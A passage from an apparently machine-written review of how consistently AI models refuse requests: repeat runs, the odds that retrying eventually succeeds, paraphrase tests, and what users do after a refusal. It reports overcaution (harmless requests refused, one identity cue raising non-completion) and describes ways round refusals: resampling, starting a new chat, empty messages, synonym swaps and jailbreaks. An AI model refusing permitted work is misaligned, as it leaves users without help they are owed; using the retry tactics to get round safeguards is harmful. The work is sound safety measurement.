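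*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) gives the clearest picture of how refusals spread across requests, though on a milder subject. It tested four models with requests for manipulative debating replies, such as personal attacks on an opponent. Each model received 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt, five times each, at temperature 1. GPT-5.5 refused 52.8% of the time. It refused 48.4% of the combinations on every run, 44.1% on none, and about 7.5% on some. If each run had carried an independent 52.8% chance of refusal, about 94% of the combinations would have had mixed outcomes. GPT-5.5's refusals therefore depended mostly on the request rather than on chance.

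Leading models can also be very consistent in refusing plainly dangerous requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology requests that any well-trained model should refuse and sent each one five times to 19 models. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and four Claude models, refused in all 75 runs. The Claude refusals all came from filtering outside the model, so they don't show how consistent the models themselves are. Qwen3 Next 80B refused in 36 of the 75 runs, but that total doesn't show whether it refused about half of the requests every time or all of them about half the time.

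Filters can vary by chance too. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity screening stopped some attempts at a task while letting identical attempts through. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna refused consistently in *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a test of how well models rank search results. It refused 142 of 6,003 ranking requests, and when the researchers sent each of the 142 again four times, it refused every time.

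The same model can consistently refuse a request through one interface and consistently answer it through another. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement. Claude Opus 4.1 refused on all 15 runs through its website but gave the same score every time through the interface for developers. GPT-5.1 Chat refused on 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another. These results cover a single request to models from 2025, but they show why researchers who report repeatability should also report how they accessed the model.

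### The arithmetic of retrying

Let *q* be the compliance probability, the share of runs on which a system gives a compliant answer to one exact request. If every reply is either an answer or a refusal, *q* is 1 minus the refusal probability. One try fails with probability 1 − *q*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then two tries both fail with probability (1 − *q*)², and *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one compliant answer is therefore

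1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Compliance probability | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A low compliance probability is good protection against someone who asks once and poor protection against someone who asks a hundred times.

Testers can use the same formula in reverse to work out what repeated refusals show about *q*. If a system refuses a request on all of *n* runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that *q* is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Four straight refusals put *q* below 53%, and twenty put it below 14%. To show that *q* is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 refusals in a row. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents that repeats each task four times, cautions that four clean runs do not establish that an agent will always behave safely.

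Published experiments confirm that repeated sampling can produce answers that a single try would miss. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without changing the wording. Every request succeeded at least once when outputs were checked only for stock refusal phrases, but only half did under a stricter judge. Some outputs were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

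The gap between those two results shows that judge errors also accumulate over many tries. A judge that mistakes 1% of refusals for answers would, over 100 tries, report success on 63% of requests that the model had refused every time. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for such mistakes and still finds that models do not reliably refuse when asked many times. Repetition therefore does have an effect, at least on the models tested, but uncorrected figures can greatly exaggerate it. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Nguyen's percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

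### Equal averages, different systems

Two hypothetical models, Fixed and Leaky, each receive the same 100 dangerous prompts. Fixed always answers 5 of them and always refuses the other 95. Leaky has a 5% chance of answering each prompt on every try. A standard test that sends each prompt once would give both models a compliance rate of about 5%.

| Share of prompts answered at least once | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 60 tries |
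|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Leaky | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |

Someone who sends each prompt 20 times gets answers to 5 prompts from Fixed and about 64 from Leaky. Averaging all the replies would still give about 5% for both models, because the average doesn't depend on which prompts the compliant replies came from.

These two models are the extreme cases. As *q* rises, the chance of at least one answer rises quickly at first and then levels off. At a given average compliance, the most prompts therefore get an answer when compliant replies are spread evenly, and the fewest when they are concentrated on a few prompts. Any model with an average compliance of 5% must answer between 5% and 64% of prompts at least once in 20 independent tries per prompt.

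The Safety Stability Index would not separate Fixed and Leaky well, because it measures how often runs agree, and Leaky's runs nearly always do. Fixed scores 1. Leaky averages about 0.95, slightly higher than three of Larsen's four models, and only about 1 in 400 of its prompts would fall below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for stability. The flip rate does separate the two models, at 0% for Fixed and 64% for Leaky over 20 runs, but it is more vulnerable to judge error.

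A rough estimate from Larsen's results puts the four small models much closer to Fixed than to Leaky. About 6% of their replies complied fully. If every combination of model and prompt had had the same 6% chance on each run, about 70% would have produced at least one fully compliant reply in 20 runs. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations (13%) did.

For those 454 combinations, Larsen calculated that the median expected number of tries to get a first full answer was 2. Larsen takes this as evidence that retrying defeats prompts that a model usually refuses, but an expected wait of two tries corresponds to a 50% chance of compliance, so the model did not usually refuse the typical prompt in this group. About 55 of the 454 needed no retrying because the model complied fully every time. The median also excludes the 87% of combinations that never produced a full answer.

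Changing a model's settings can still move it towards Leaky without changing its average compliance. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from two Llama 2 models under many settings. Compliance on a single try stayed at about 20% across most of them, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries was higher under the more random settings. Greater randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These effects cancelled out in the average, while the small chances added up over 49 tries.

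The same kind of cancellation affects ordinary repeat tests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated an evaluation with random sampling switched off. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of individual verdicts changed from run to run, but changes in one direction nearly balanced changes in the other. A developer who repeats a whole test and gets almost the same score may therefore wrongly conclude that each decision is stable too.

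A better report would give the share of prompts answered at least once in one try, two tries, and so on. *V³AST-Bench* calculates this from its four runs. If an agent fails a task on *k* of the four, the chance that *n* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one failure is

1 − C(4 − *k*, *n*) / C(4, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A task with one failure in four contributes 25% for one run, 50% for two and 100% for four. Averaging over all the tasks gives a curve that would be flat for Fixed and steep for Leaky. The curve stops at the number of runs the tester made, so four runs can't show what happens after a hundred.

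### When retrying does worse than the formula

The formula requires *q* for the specific request, and using the average across requests instead can give a badly wrong answer. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of ranking requests, and using that average would give each retry a 98% chance of success, but none of the 568 retries succeeded. The tries are correlated in the sense that a refusal is evidence that the system always refuses that request. With Fixed, a single refusal proves that every retry will also be refused.

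When a user retries within the same conversation, the earlier refusal becomes part of the model's input, so the next try may have a different *q*. The formula fits best when each try starts a new conversation.

OpenAI applies extra checks to accounts with a high volume of flagged requests, which can lower *q* as *n* grows, and Anthropic charges for some refusals. A compliant answer may also be wrong, and someone who gets one after 49 refusals may lack the expertise to judge it.

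### Who gains from retrying

The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests. Suppose a system answers a harmless question 90% of the time and a dangerous one 2% of the time. Someone who asks twice has a 99% chance of getting an answer to the harmless question and a 4% chance of getting one to the dangerous question. Those odds are tolerable, but someone who asks the dangerous question 100 times has an 87% chance of an answer. Randomness therefore means that ordinary users occasionally have to ask twice, and it gives little protection against a person or program that keeps trying.

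If the developer made each decision match the system's most common one, this system would always answer the harmless question and never the dangerous one, both of which are improvements. But it would also always refuse a harmless question that it now refuses 60% of the time. At present, a user who asks that question three times has a 78% chance of getting an answer. If a developer makes decisions more consistent without also making them more accurate, retrying stops working for some users who now rely on it.

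Retrying a refused request has limited value. Jordan found that when a model refused a harmless request, it usually refused again if it received the same words. Changing the input can work where repetition fails. On one set of programming questions, GPT-6 Luna refused 16 ranking requests, but only 9 after the researchers shuffled the candidate answers.

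## How much the wording of a request changes the decision

Paraphrase consistency is harder to measure than repeatability, because the tester has to show that two different wordings really ask for the same thing.

### How a paraphrase test works

A tester writes several versions of one request with the same intent, discards any whose meaning has changed, sends the rest to the system and compares its decisions. Versions with the same meaning should get the same decision, so if the system answers one and refuses another, one of those decisions must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

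The best-known early test suites were not built to measure how wording changes a model's decision. XSTest has 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000 similar prompts, but both score each prompt separately. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions, came closer to measuring the effect of wording. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) cites SORRY-Bench's finding that technical terms and persuasive language made models comply more often. XSTest has also become too easy for current models. The six that Jordan tested in August 2026 refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of its requests.

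Rewording a request without changing its intent takes care. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a model to rewrite requests at three levels. The first keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one, and the third may drop any number, so only the first produces strict paraphrases. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also tells its rewriting model not to add urgency, secrecy or suspicious framing, since these could change what a request suggests about the person asking.

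The easiest way to check a reworded request is to have software convert it and the original into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how close the two lists are. A stricter way is to have judges compare the two versions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models handle dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, used two AI models as judges. Each separately assessed whether a rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. Of 285 rewrites, 262 passed, so even a recent model rewording short questions failed about one time in twelve.

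The tester also has to run each version several times, because the decision can flip between two runs of the same wording. With only one run of each version, a flip may not be caused by the change in wording.

### ParaGuard

The "semantic confusion" study by Anonto and colleagues measured how consistently models treat paraphrases of the same prompt. It found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often but differ a hundredfold in confusion, the study's measure of inconsistency across paraphrases. Its test set, ParaGuard, starts with 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections. A program wrote five variants of each prompt by swapping words, changing the level of formality, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the whole prompt.

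Each variant had to pass three automatic gates:

- Its similarity in meaning to the original had to be at least 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical.
- Its overlap in characters with the original could be at most 0.90, which removed trivial edits.
- Its risk score, averaged from three moderation tools, had to fall between 0.30 and 0.70.

This left 10,724 prompts. Anonto and colleagues sent each one to nine models at temperature 0 and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't". For each refused prompt *r*, they then found the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning and scored each pair:

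score(*a*, *r*) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Here *a* is the accepted prompt. Drift is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the difference in the probability the model assigns to each token, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how hard each prompt as a whole is for the model to predict.

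The Confusion Index of a refused prompt is its average score over the five pairs, and a model's Confusion Index is the average over all the prompts it refused. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. The Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index, which shows how much confusion varies from prompt to prompt.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
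|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |

In whole numbers, 204 of Mistral's 499 refusals passed the 0.75 cut-off, and 2 of Qwen's 500 did.

Much of that gap comes from where the cut-off lies. The two models' average indexes differ by only 0.067, but Mistral's is just below the 0.75 cut-off and Qwen's is well below it. If each model's scores follow a bell curve with the reported average and spread, a cut-off of 0.70 would give rates of roughly 83% and 19%, a fourfold difference. Anonto and colleagues chose 0.75 after trying a range of values.

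A deeper problem is that the score rises as the model processes the two prompts more differently. If a model refused a prompt and then accepted an identical one, all three parts of the score would be zero, so the clearest possible contradiction would count as no confusion. The score also depends on each model's internal representations, so it measures each model on a different scale.

The accepted prompts in each comparison may not be paraphrases of the refused one. The program picks the five nearest prompts from everything the model accepted, whatever their cluster and however distant they are. Within a cluster, the 0.60 gate is loose because the similarity score reflects topic more than purpose. A question about getting into your own locked suitcase would probably pass as similar to one about getting into someone else's. When Anonto and colleagues grouped Mistral's results, the highest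 Confusion Rate, 64.3%, came from prompts that shared most of their characters with the original but differed in meaning. That group contained only about 14 refusals, so this is weak evidence that the rate partly reflects changes of meaning.

The refusal labels are also unreliable, because phrase matching can misjudge refusal rates. In Jordan's tests, the error was larger than Mistral's entire refusal rate, which is under 5%.

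Counting the clusters that contain both a refusal and an answer would be simpler and more informative. A cluster has at most six prompts, so Mistral's 499 refusals could fill about 83 clusters completely, which would be perfectly consistent, or they could be spread over 499 clusters that each also contain an answered paraphrase. The published scores don't show which is closer to the truth, so the study doesn't establish that Qwen is more consistent than Mistral.

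### Refusal Boundary Entropy

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested malware-related requests that models ought to refuse: 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. Heverin reworded each one 25 times by giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail requested, adding limits, or making the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin then sorted the replies by hand into refusals, partial answers and full answers.

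To summarise the results, Heverin uses Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is:

Refusal Boundary Entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The sum runs over the three outcomes, and *p*ᵢ is the share of replies with outcome *i*. If every reply is a refusal, the entropy is 0. An even split between refusals and full answers gives 1, and an even three-way split gives the maximum, about 1.58.

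| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 94.72% | 95.63% |
| Partial answers | 1.70% | 0.98% |
| Full answers | 3.58% | 3.38% |
| Entropy of all replies together | 0.346 | 0.293 |
| Requests with at least one non-refusal | 31.8% | 27.7% |

Heverin concludes that GPT-4o enforces refusals more tightly, but the difference is only 21 requests with a non-refusal against 18. A gap of less than one percentage point in the refusal rate could easily arise by chance.

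The entropy of all replies together is calculated from the first three rows of the table, so it adds no information to them. It would be the same whether the non-refusals all came from four requests or were spread over all 66. The entropy of each request's own 25 replies is informative about the boundary, and its median was zero for both models. Most requests got a refusal however Heverin phrased them, and all the instability came from a minority.

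The content of the request mattered more than the style of rewording, which had a statistically detectable but weak effect. GPT-4.1 refused 76% of requests for the text of a ransom note and GPT-4o refused 84%, while both models refused every request for working malware.

Two features of the design probably make the models' decisions look less stable than they are. Heverin kept only requests that a model had refused and did not resend the originals to see how often they would be accepted, so some of the flips may be due to chance. Some of the rewordings also ask for less. Writing something harmful and describing it in general terms are different requests, so a model that refuses the first and agrees to the second may well be right both times.

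### Cleaner tests and newer models

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita avoided most of these problems. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym, after an independent judge had confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. They ran every version ten times on eight small and mid-sized open models, including five sizes of Qwen3.5. The swap lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, they replaced a word they expected to have no influence, and refusal rates changed by at most 2 points, which rules out chance as the explanation for the drop.

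The effect is larger than everyday rewording would typically produce, though, because Zhang and colleagues chose the word most likely to matter in each prompt. A user who guesses at random which word caused the refusal would do worse.

There is less evidence for larger commercial models. Gondil sent each of 300 requests in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 made the same decision on all three wordings for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. Gondil ran each wording only once, so these figures also include variation that would occur if the same wording were repeated, and the effect of wording alone is smaller than they suggest.

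The operator's standing instructions can affect refusals more than the user's wording. Weidener and colleagues sent 36 biology prompts to five models under several versions of those instructions. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A filter was behind most of the Claude refusals, which would explain their steadier rates if the operator's instructions have little effect on it.

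Filters are also sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open safety classifiers on reworded chatbot replies, using a small language model to check that the meaning was unchanged. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which labels it unsafe. Fewer than 1% of the replies that a classifier had confidently scored as safe changed label under at least one rewording, compared with 24% to 83% of replies with middling scores. Where such a classifier checks replies, these label changes add to the variation between runs.

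### Who seems to be asking

A request also carries hints about its sender, and some models react to them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 chatbots on 38 topics, including vaccine safety, the death penalty and online betting. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who pressed the chatbots for their opinions in Brazilian Portuguese. On each topic it held three separate five-turn conversations, posing first as someone undecided, then as someone who agreed with a claim, and then as someone who disagreed with it. Another model then judged whether the chatbot's last reply agreed, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

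Llama 4 Maverick refused in 34 of 114 conversations (29.8%), but it refused all three users on only 3 of the 38 topics (7.9%). Those 3 topics account for 9 of the 34 refusals. The other 25 came from topics where it refused only one or two users, so there must be at least 13 such topics. Llama 4 Maverick therefore refused to discuss the question with one user and discussed it with another on at least a third of the topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 8.8% and 7.9% of conversations, respectively, and never refused all three users on the same topic.

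The experiment by Nogueira and colleagues can't show whether the user's opinion decided who got an answer. The simulated user wrote freely, so the three conversations on a topic differed in much more than the opinion, and each took place only once. The experiment does show that reporting results by topic can be misleading. Someone who read only that figure would think that Llama 4 Maverick avoids a few subjects and discusses the rest.

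Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, isolated the effect of a hint about identity much more tightly. They asked Gemma 3 12B to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia and put a short self-description before the task. Changing only "White" to "Black" in that description did not make the task more dangerous, but it made the model 7.5 percentage points more likely not to complete the sentence.

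Of the 1,743 failures across all conditions, only 38 were refusals in the usual sense, where the model cited a policy or declined outright. In the rest, the model sidestepped the task, for example by asking for "the full prompt" when it already had it. The user gets no answer either way, but a developer who looks for the cause in the safety training might not find it there.

Haq and Saldías also report that the model sidestepped far fewer tasks when the user wrote in African American English (116) or Singapore English (16) without stating an identity than when the user said he was Black (630). Plain standard English with no stated identity led to 95 sidestepped tasks, which suggests that leaving out the self-description accounts for most of the drop. Haq and Saldías instead interpret the drop as evidence that writing in a dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

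### When a new wording should change the answer

Paraphrase consistency is only desirable when the meaning really is the same. Compare these two pairs of requests:

- "How do I kill the moss on my patio?" and "How do I get rid of the moss on my patio?"
- "How do I open a suitcase if I've forgotten the combination?" and "How do I open my flatmate's suitcase without her finding out?"

A system that refuses to help kill moss but agrees to help get rid of it has made an unjustified flip. The word "kill" is alarming in some sentences, but here it isn't evidence of what the person intends. Answering the first suitcase question and refusing the second is a legitimate flip, because the second request is evidence that the owner would object, even if the method of opening the suitcase is identical.

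Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference precise:

odds of harmful intent after reading the wording = odds before × *P*(wording | harmful intent) / *P*(wording | harmless intent)

Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask how to open a suitcase want to get into someone else's. If the phrase "without her finding out" is 100 times as common among those people as among the rest, it raises the chance of harmful intent from 1% to about 50%, so a different decision makes sense. Harmless and harmful users say "kill the moss" about equally often, so that phrase barely changes the chance of harmful intent and the decision should stay the same.

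How well a phrase indicates honest intent can change, because people choose their words with the system in mind. "I'm a locksmith" is reassuring only as long as thieves rarely write it. Once a system is known to accept the claim, thieves have good reason to make it, and it stops being evidence. Developers therefore can't permanently settle which changes of wording should lead to a different decision.

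A new wording can also change what the system is asked to provide. Jordan took 265 borderline or harmless requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, that a model had sometimes refused. Jordan rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic and sent each one four times. The models never refused 263 of them. Based on the original refusal rates, only about 29 would have avoided refusal in all four attempts if the rewriting had made no difference. An explanation usually gives a would-be wrongdoer less help than a finished script, so most of these changes in decision look legitimate. Jordan did not test rewordings that asked for the same usable output, so some of the effect may still come from the wording alone.

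Both effects can occur in the same request. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B 108 statements, each in three forms. The model refused 29.6% of the plain statements, but only 8.3% when they were phrased as questions. That drop may be reasonable, since asking about a claim is not the same as endorsing it. In the third form, the user asked the question and then affirmed the statement. This restored the endorsement, so the refusal rate should have returned to 29.6%, but it rose only to 19.4%. About half of the original drop was therefore unrelated to whether the user endorsed the claim.

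A flip rate counts every changed decision the same way, whether the change corrects an error or introduces one. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of how retrieved documents affect safety filters, counts the two kinds of change separately. This requires someone to judge which decisions are right, which consistency tests were meant to avoid.

Another solution is to test changes that should affect the decision as well as those that shouldn't. The main part of Weidener's *RefusalBench* tests the first kind, using 47 sets of three protein-design requests that keep the task much the same but change the target from an ordinary human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Youden's *J* measures how well a model distinguishes high-risk requests from benign ones. It is the share of high-risk requests refused minus the share of benign ones refused, so a model that refused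 everything would score 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* of the 19 models, 0.787, though it was only seventh in how often it refused.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of test. Each of its 115 sets has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Four people checked the sets and judged the ambiguous versions to be ambiguous 97.8% of the time. The researchers scored replies from 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for harmfulness and helpfulness instead of counting refusals. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies about equally often, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of the same task. On the ambiguous requests, where it is hardest to say what the right decision would be, small changes of wording that kept the same intent often moved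 models between safe and unsafe replies.

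## What people do after a refusal

Repeating or rewording a refused request sometimes produces an answer. If people notice this, they could learn from inconsistent refusals to keep testing the system's limits. In the chat logs that researchers have studied, though, people most often send nothing more in the conversation after a refusal.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness already in the models to measure how refusals affect users, since chance partly decides which of many near-identical requests a model refuses. Assigning refusals at random instead would mean answering risky requests that the model normally refuses, and a company that rents someone else's model can't change its refusals anyway.

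Kireyev used two collections of real conversations released with users' consent, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025 and cover 15 models. Kireyev kept those in which OpenAI's moderation tool rated the first message as at least slightly risky, then checked whether the model's first reply was a refusal and whether the user sent another message after it.

Researchers can compare like with like through matching, in which software pairs each refused request with an answered one that has nearly the same meaning and the same level of risk. Some pairs are word-for-word duplicates. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once.

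Matching discards every request that has no close twin, so Kireyev's main estimate uses a method that keeps them all. It relies on two statistical models. One predicts how likely each user would be to continue after an answer, and the other predicts how likely the chatbot was to refuse each request. In outline, the calculation is

effect = average of (*Y* − *m*) over refused conversations − weighted average of (*Y* − *m*) over answered conversations

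Here *Y* is 1 if the user continued and 0 if not, and *m* is the predicted chance of continuing after an answer. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, *m* was 0.29 and the user left, so the difference was −0.29. The second average corrects for errors in the predictions by measuring how far off they were when the chatbot answered, with the most weight on requests it was likely to refuse. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because, with enough data, it is correct if either of the two models is correct.

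Some models appear in more than one pool of conversations, so Kireyev studied 19 combinations of model and pool. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. "Risky" in the table means a pool that Kireyev drew entirely from requests with some sign of risk.

| Model | Conversations | Change in the share who continue (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
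| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
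| Koala 13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama 13B | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six effects are too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most people who send such requests leave after one reply anyway, so the seven drops are large relative to the number who would have stayed. By Kireyev's estimates, refusals stopped between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have continued.

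A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have exaggerated the effect of refusals on users leaving. For Koala 13B, the raw gap was 21 points and the adjusted gap was 3. People who send the riskiest requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so the raw gap includes departures that the refusal didn't cause.

Kireyev's method can still go wrong if something affects both the refusal and the user's next move but is missed by both the text comparison and the risk score. The results also depend on how refusals are labelled. When a different AI judge labelled them, Vicuna 13B's drop shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the results for the other six models held up. GPT-4o's two results differ by more than a factor of two, so the effect depends partly on who is using the model.

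### The next message

Kireyev then had an AI judge sort the messages that people sent after a refusal. The 13 groups contain about 22,000 refusals, and users sent another message in the same conversation after only 3,046 of them (about 14%). For comparison, the judge also sorted 2,000 messages that followed an answer.

| What the next message did | After a refusal | After an answer | After a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
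|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded the request | 58.3% | 82.8% | 60.8% |
| Tried a jailbreak or escalated | 19.5% | 6.5% | 17.3% |
| Moved to a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Complained | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Thanked the model or made small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Did something else | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Empty messages, as a share of all | 13.0% | 0.7% | 41.0% |

A high rate of retrying after a refusal means little by itself. In the first row, people repeated or refined their requests even more often after an answer, because they normally use chatbots this way. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies about 31% of all user messages in WildChat as further attempts at an earlier request.

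The jailbreak row is more informative. Tactics such as asking the model to play a character without rules, or threatening it, were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. Kireyev didn't match these messages for content, so part of that gap probably comes from the kind of user whom models refuse. Refusals also drive away casual users, which raises the share of determined ones among those who stay. Jailbreak attempts followed only about 2% of refusals, at least within the same conversation.

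GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception in Kireyev's results because its users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal. They retried or escalated the request in 78% of their non-empty messages. They used jailbreak-style tactics in 17.3% of messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after an answer. Of all follow-ups, 41% contained no text. An empty message makes the model produce a new reply, and in a spot check that reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

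Kireyev attributes the increase to a group of persistent users rather than to the model. About three quarters of these conversations came from people who appear in the data more than once, so a few very persistent people could shift the average. Treating each person's conversations as related, rather than as independent evidence, made the margin of error more than six times as wide, so the increase was no longer distinguishable from zero. Kireyev also redid the matching, pairing each refused request only with an answered request from a different person. The estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points, as one would expect if the increase came from the same people returning with the same requests. One of them had submitted the same jailbreak text in two conversations, leaving when the model refused it and carrying on when the model answered.

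This explanation is convincing for the average, but the model probably contributed too. Persistent users may simply have found a model on which persisting took little effort. The non-empty messages in this group resemble those in the other groups, where retries and jailbreaks also made up about 78%. The group differs in its empty messages, which work only if the model sometimes reverses its decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were also very short, with a median of 62 characters against 349 for the November GPT-4 Turbo. The estimated increase was 14.3 points after its shorter refusals and about zero after its longer ones, though neither figure is precise.

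### Trying again in a new conversation

A user who sends nothing more in a conversation may not have given up. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and linked similar ones into "trees" that show how people revised them. In 94.2% of cases, the revised request was in a different conversation from the earlier version. Some of the people Kireyev counts as leaving may therefore have opened a new chat and sent the same request again.

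Deshmukh and colleagues found that after a model refused a sensitive request, 17% of the next requests were the same text, sent again within two hours. After an answer, the figure was 8%, presumably because some people wanted another version of the story. Resending was thus about twice as common after a refusal, but most people still did something else.

For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal avoided another one. Among people who had tried both ways, 28% succeeded in a new conversation and only 7% in the old one, where the earlier refusal was still in the model's context. Someone who resends a few times could easily discover that starting a new conversation works better.

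Refusals do not seem to be the main cause of persistence. People who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories revised the explicit ones more, producing trees 1.78 times as large. Models refused about 23% of explicit requests and 1.9% of the others, but explicit trees were still 1.54 times as large when no request in the tree was refused. These users apparently kept going because they wanted more of the material.

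In 83.1% of the trees that contained a jailbreak, the first jailbreak was in the first request, so Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people usually start with a jailbreak rather than try one after a refusal. That figure is probably too high. Two requests join the same tree only if their first 300 tokens overlap heavily, so someone who pastes a long jailbreak text in front of a refused request will usually start a new tree, and the jailbreak will be counted as a first request. People may also have learned to start with a jailbreak because earlier, unrelated requests were refused.

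Much of Kireyev's data also comes from WildChat, so the two studies are not independent evidence. WildChat offered free and fairly anonymous access to OpenAI's models, and Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that this attracted people who wanted to send disallowed requests. Ordinary subscribers may well probe the models' limits less.

### What users report

A survey can reach people who would never appear in such logs. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, after screening a sample of 3,270 adults that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity.

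Of those who answered, 58% said that a chatbot had never intentionally refused them anything. Grosse and Ebert asked the others whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused at first. Of these, 114 had tried once, 117 had tried several times and 107 had never tried. The 231 who had tried were about two thirds of those who answered this second question, and about a quarter of all the regular users.

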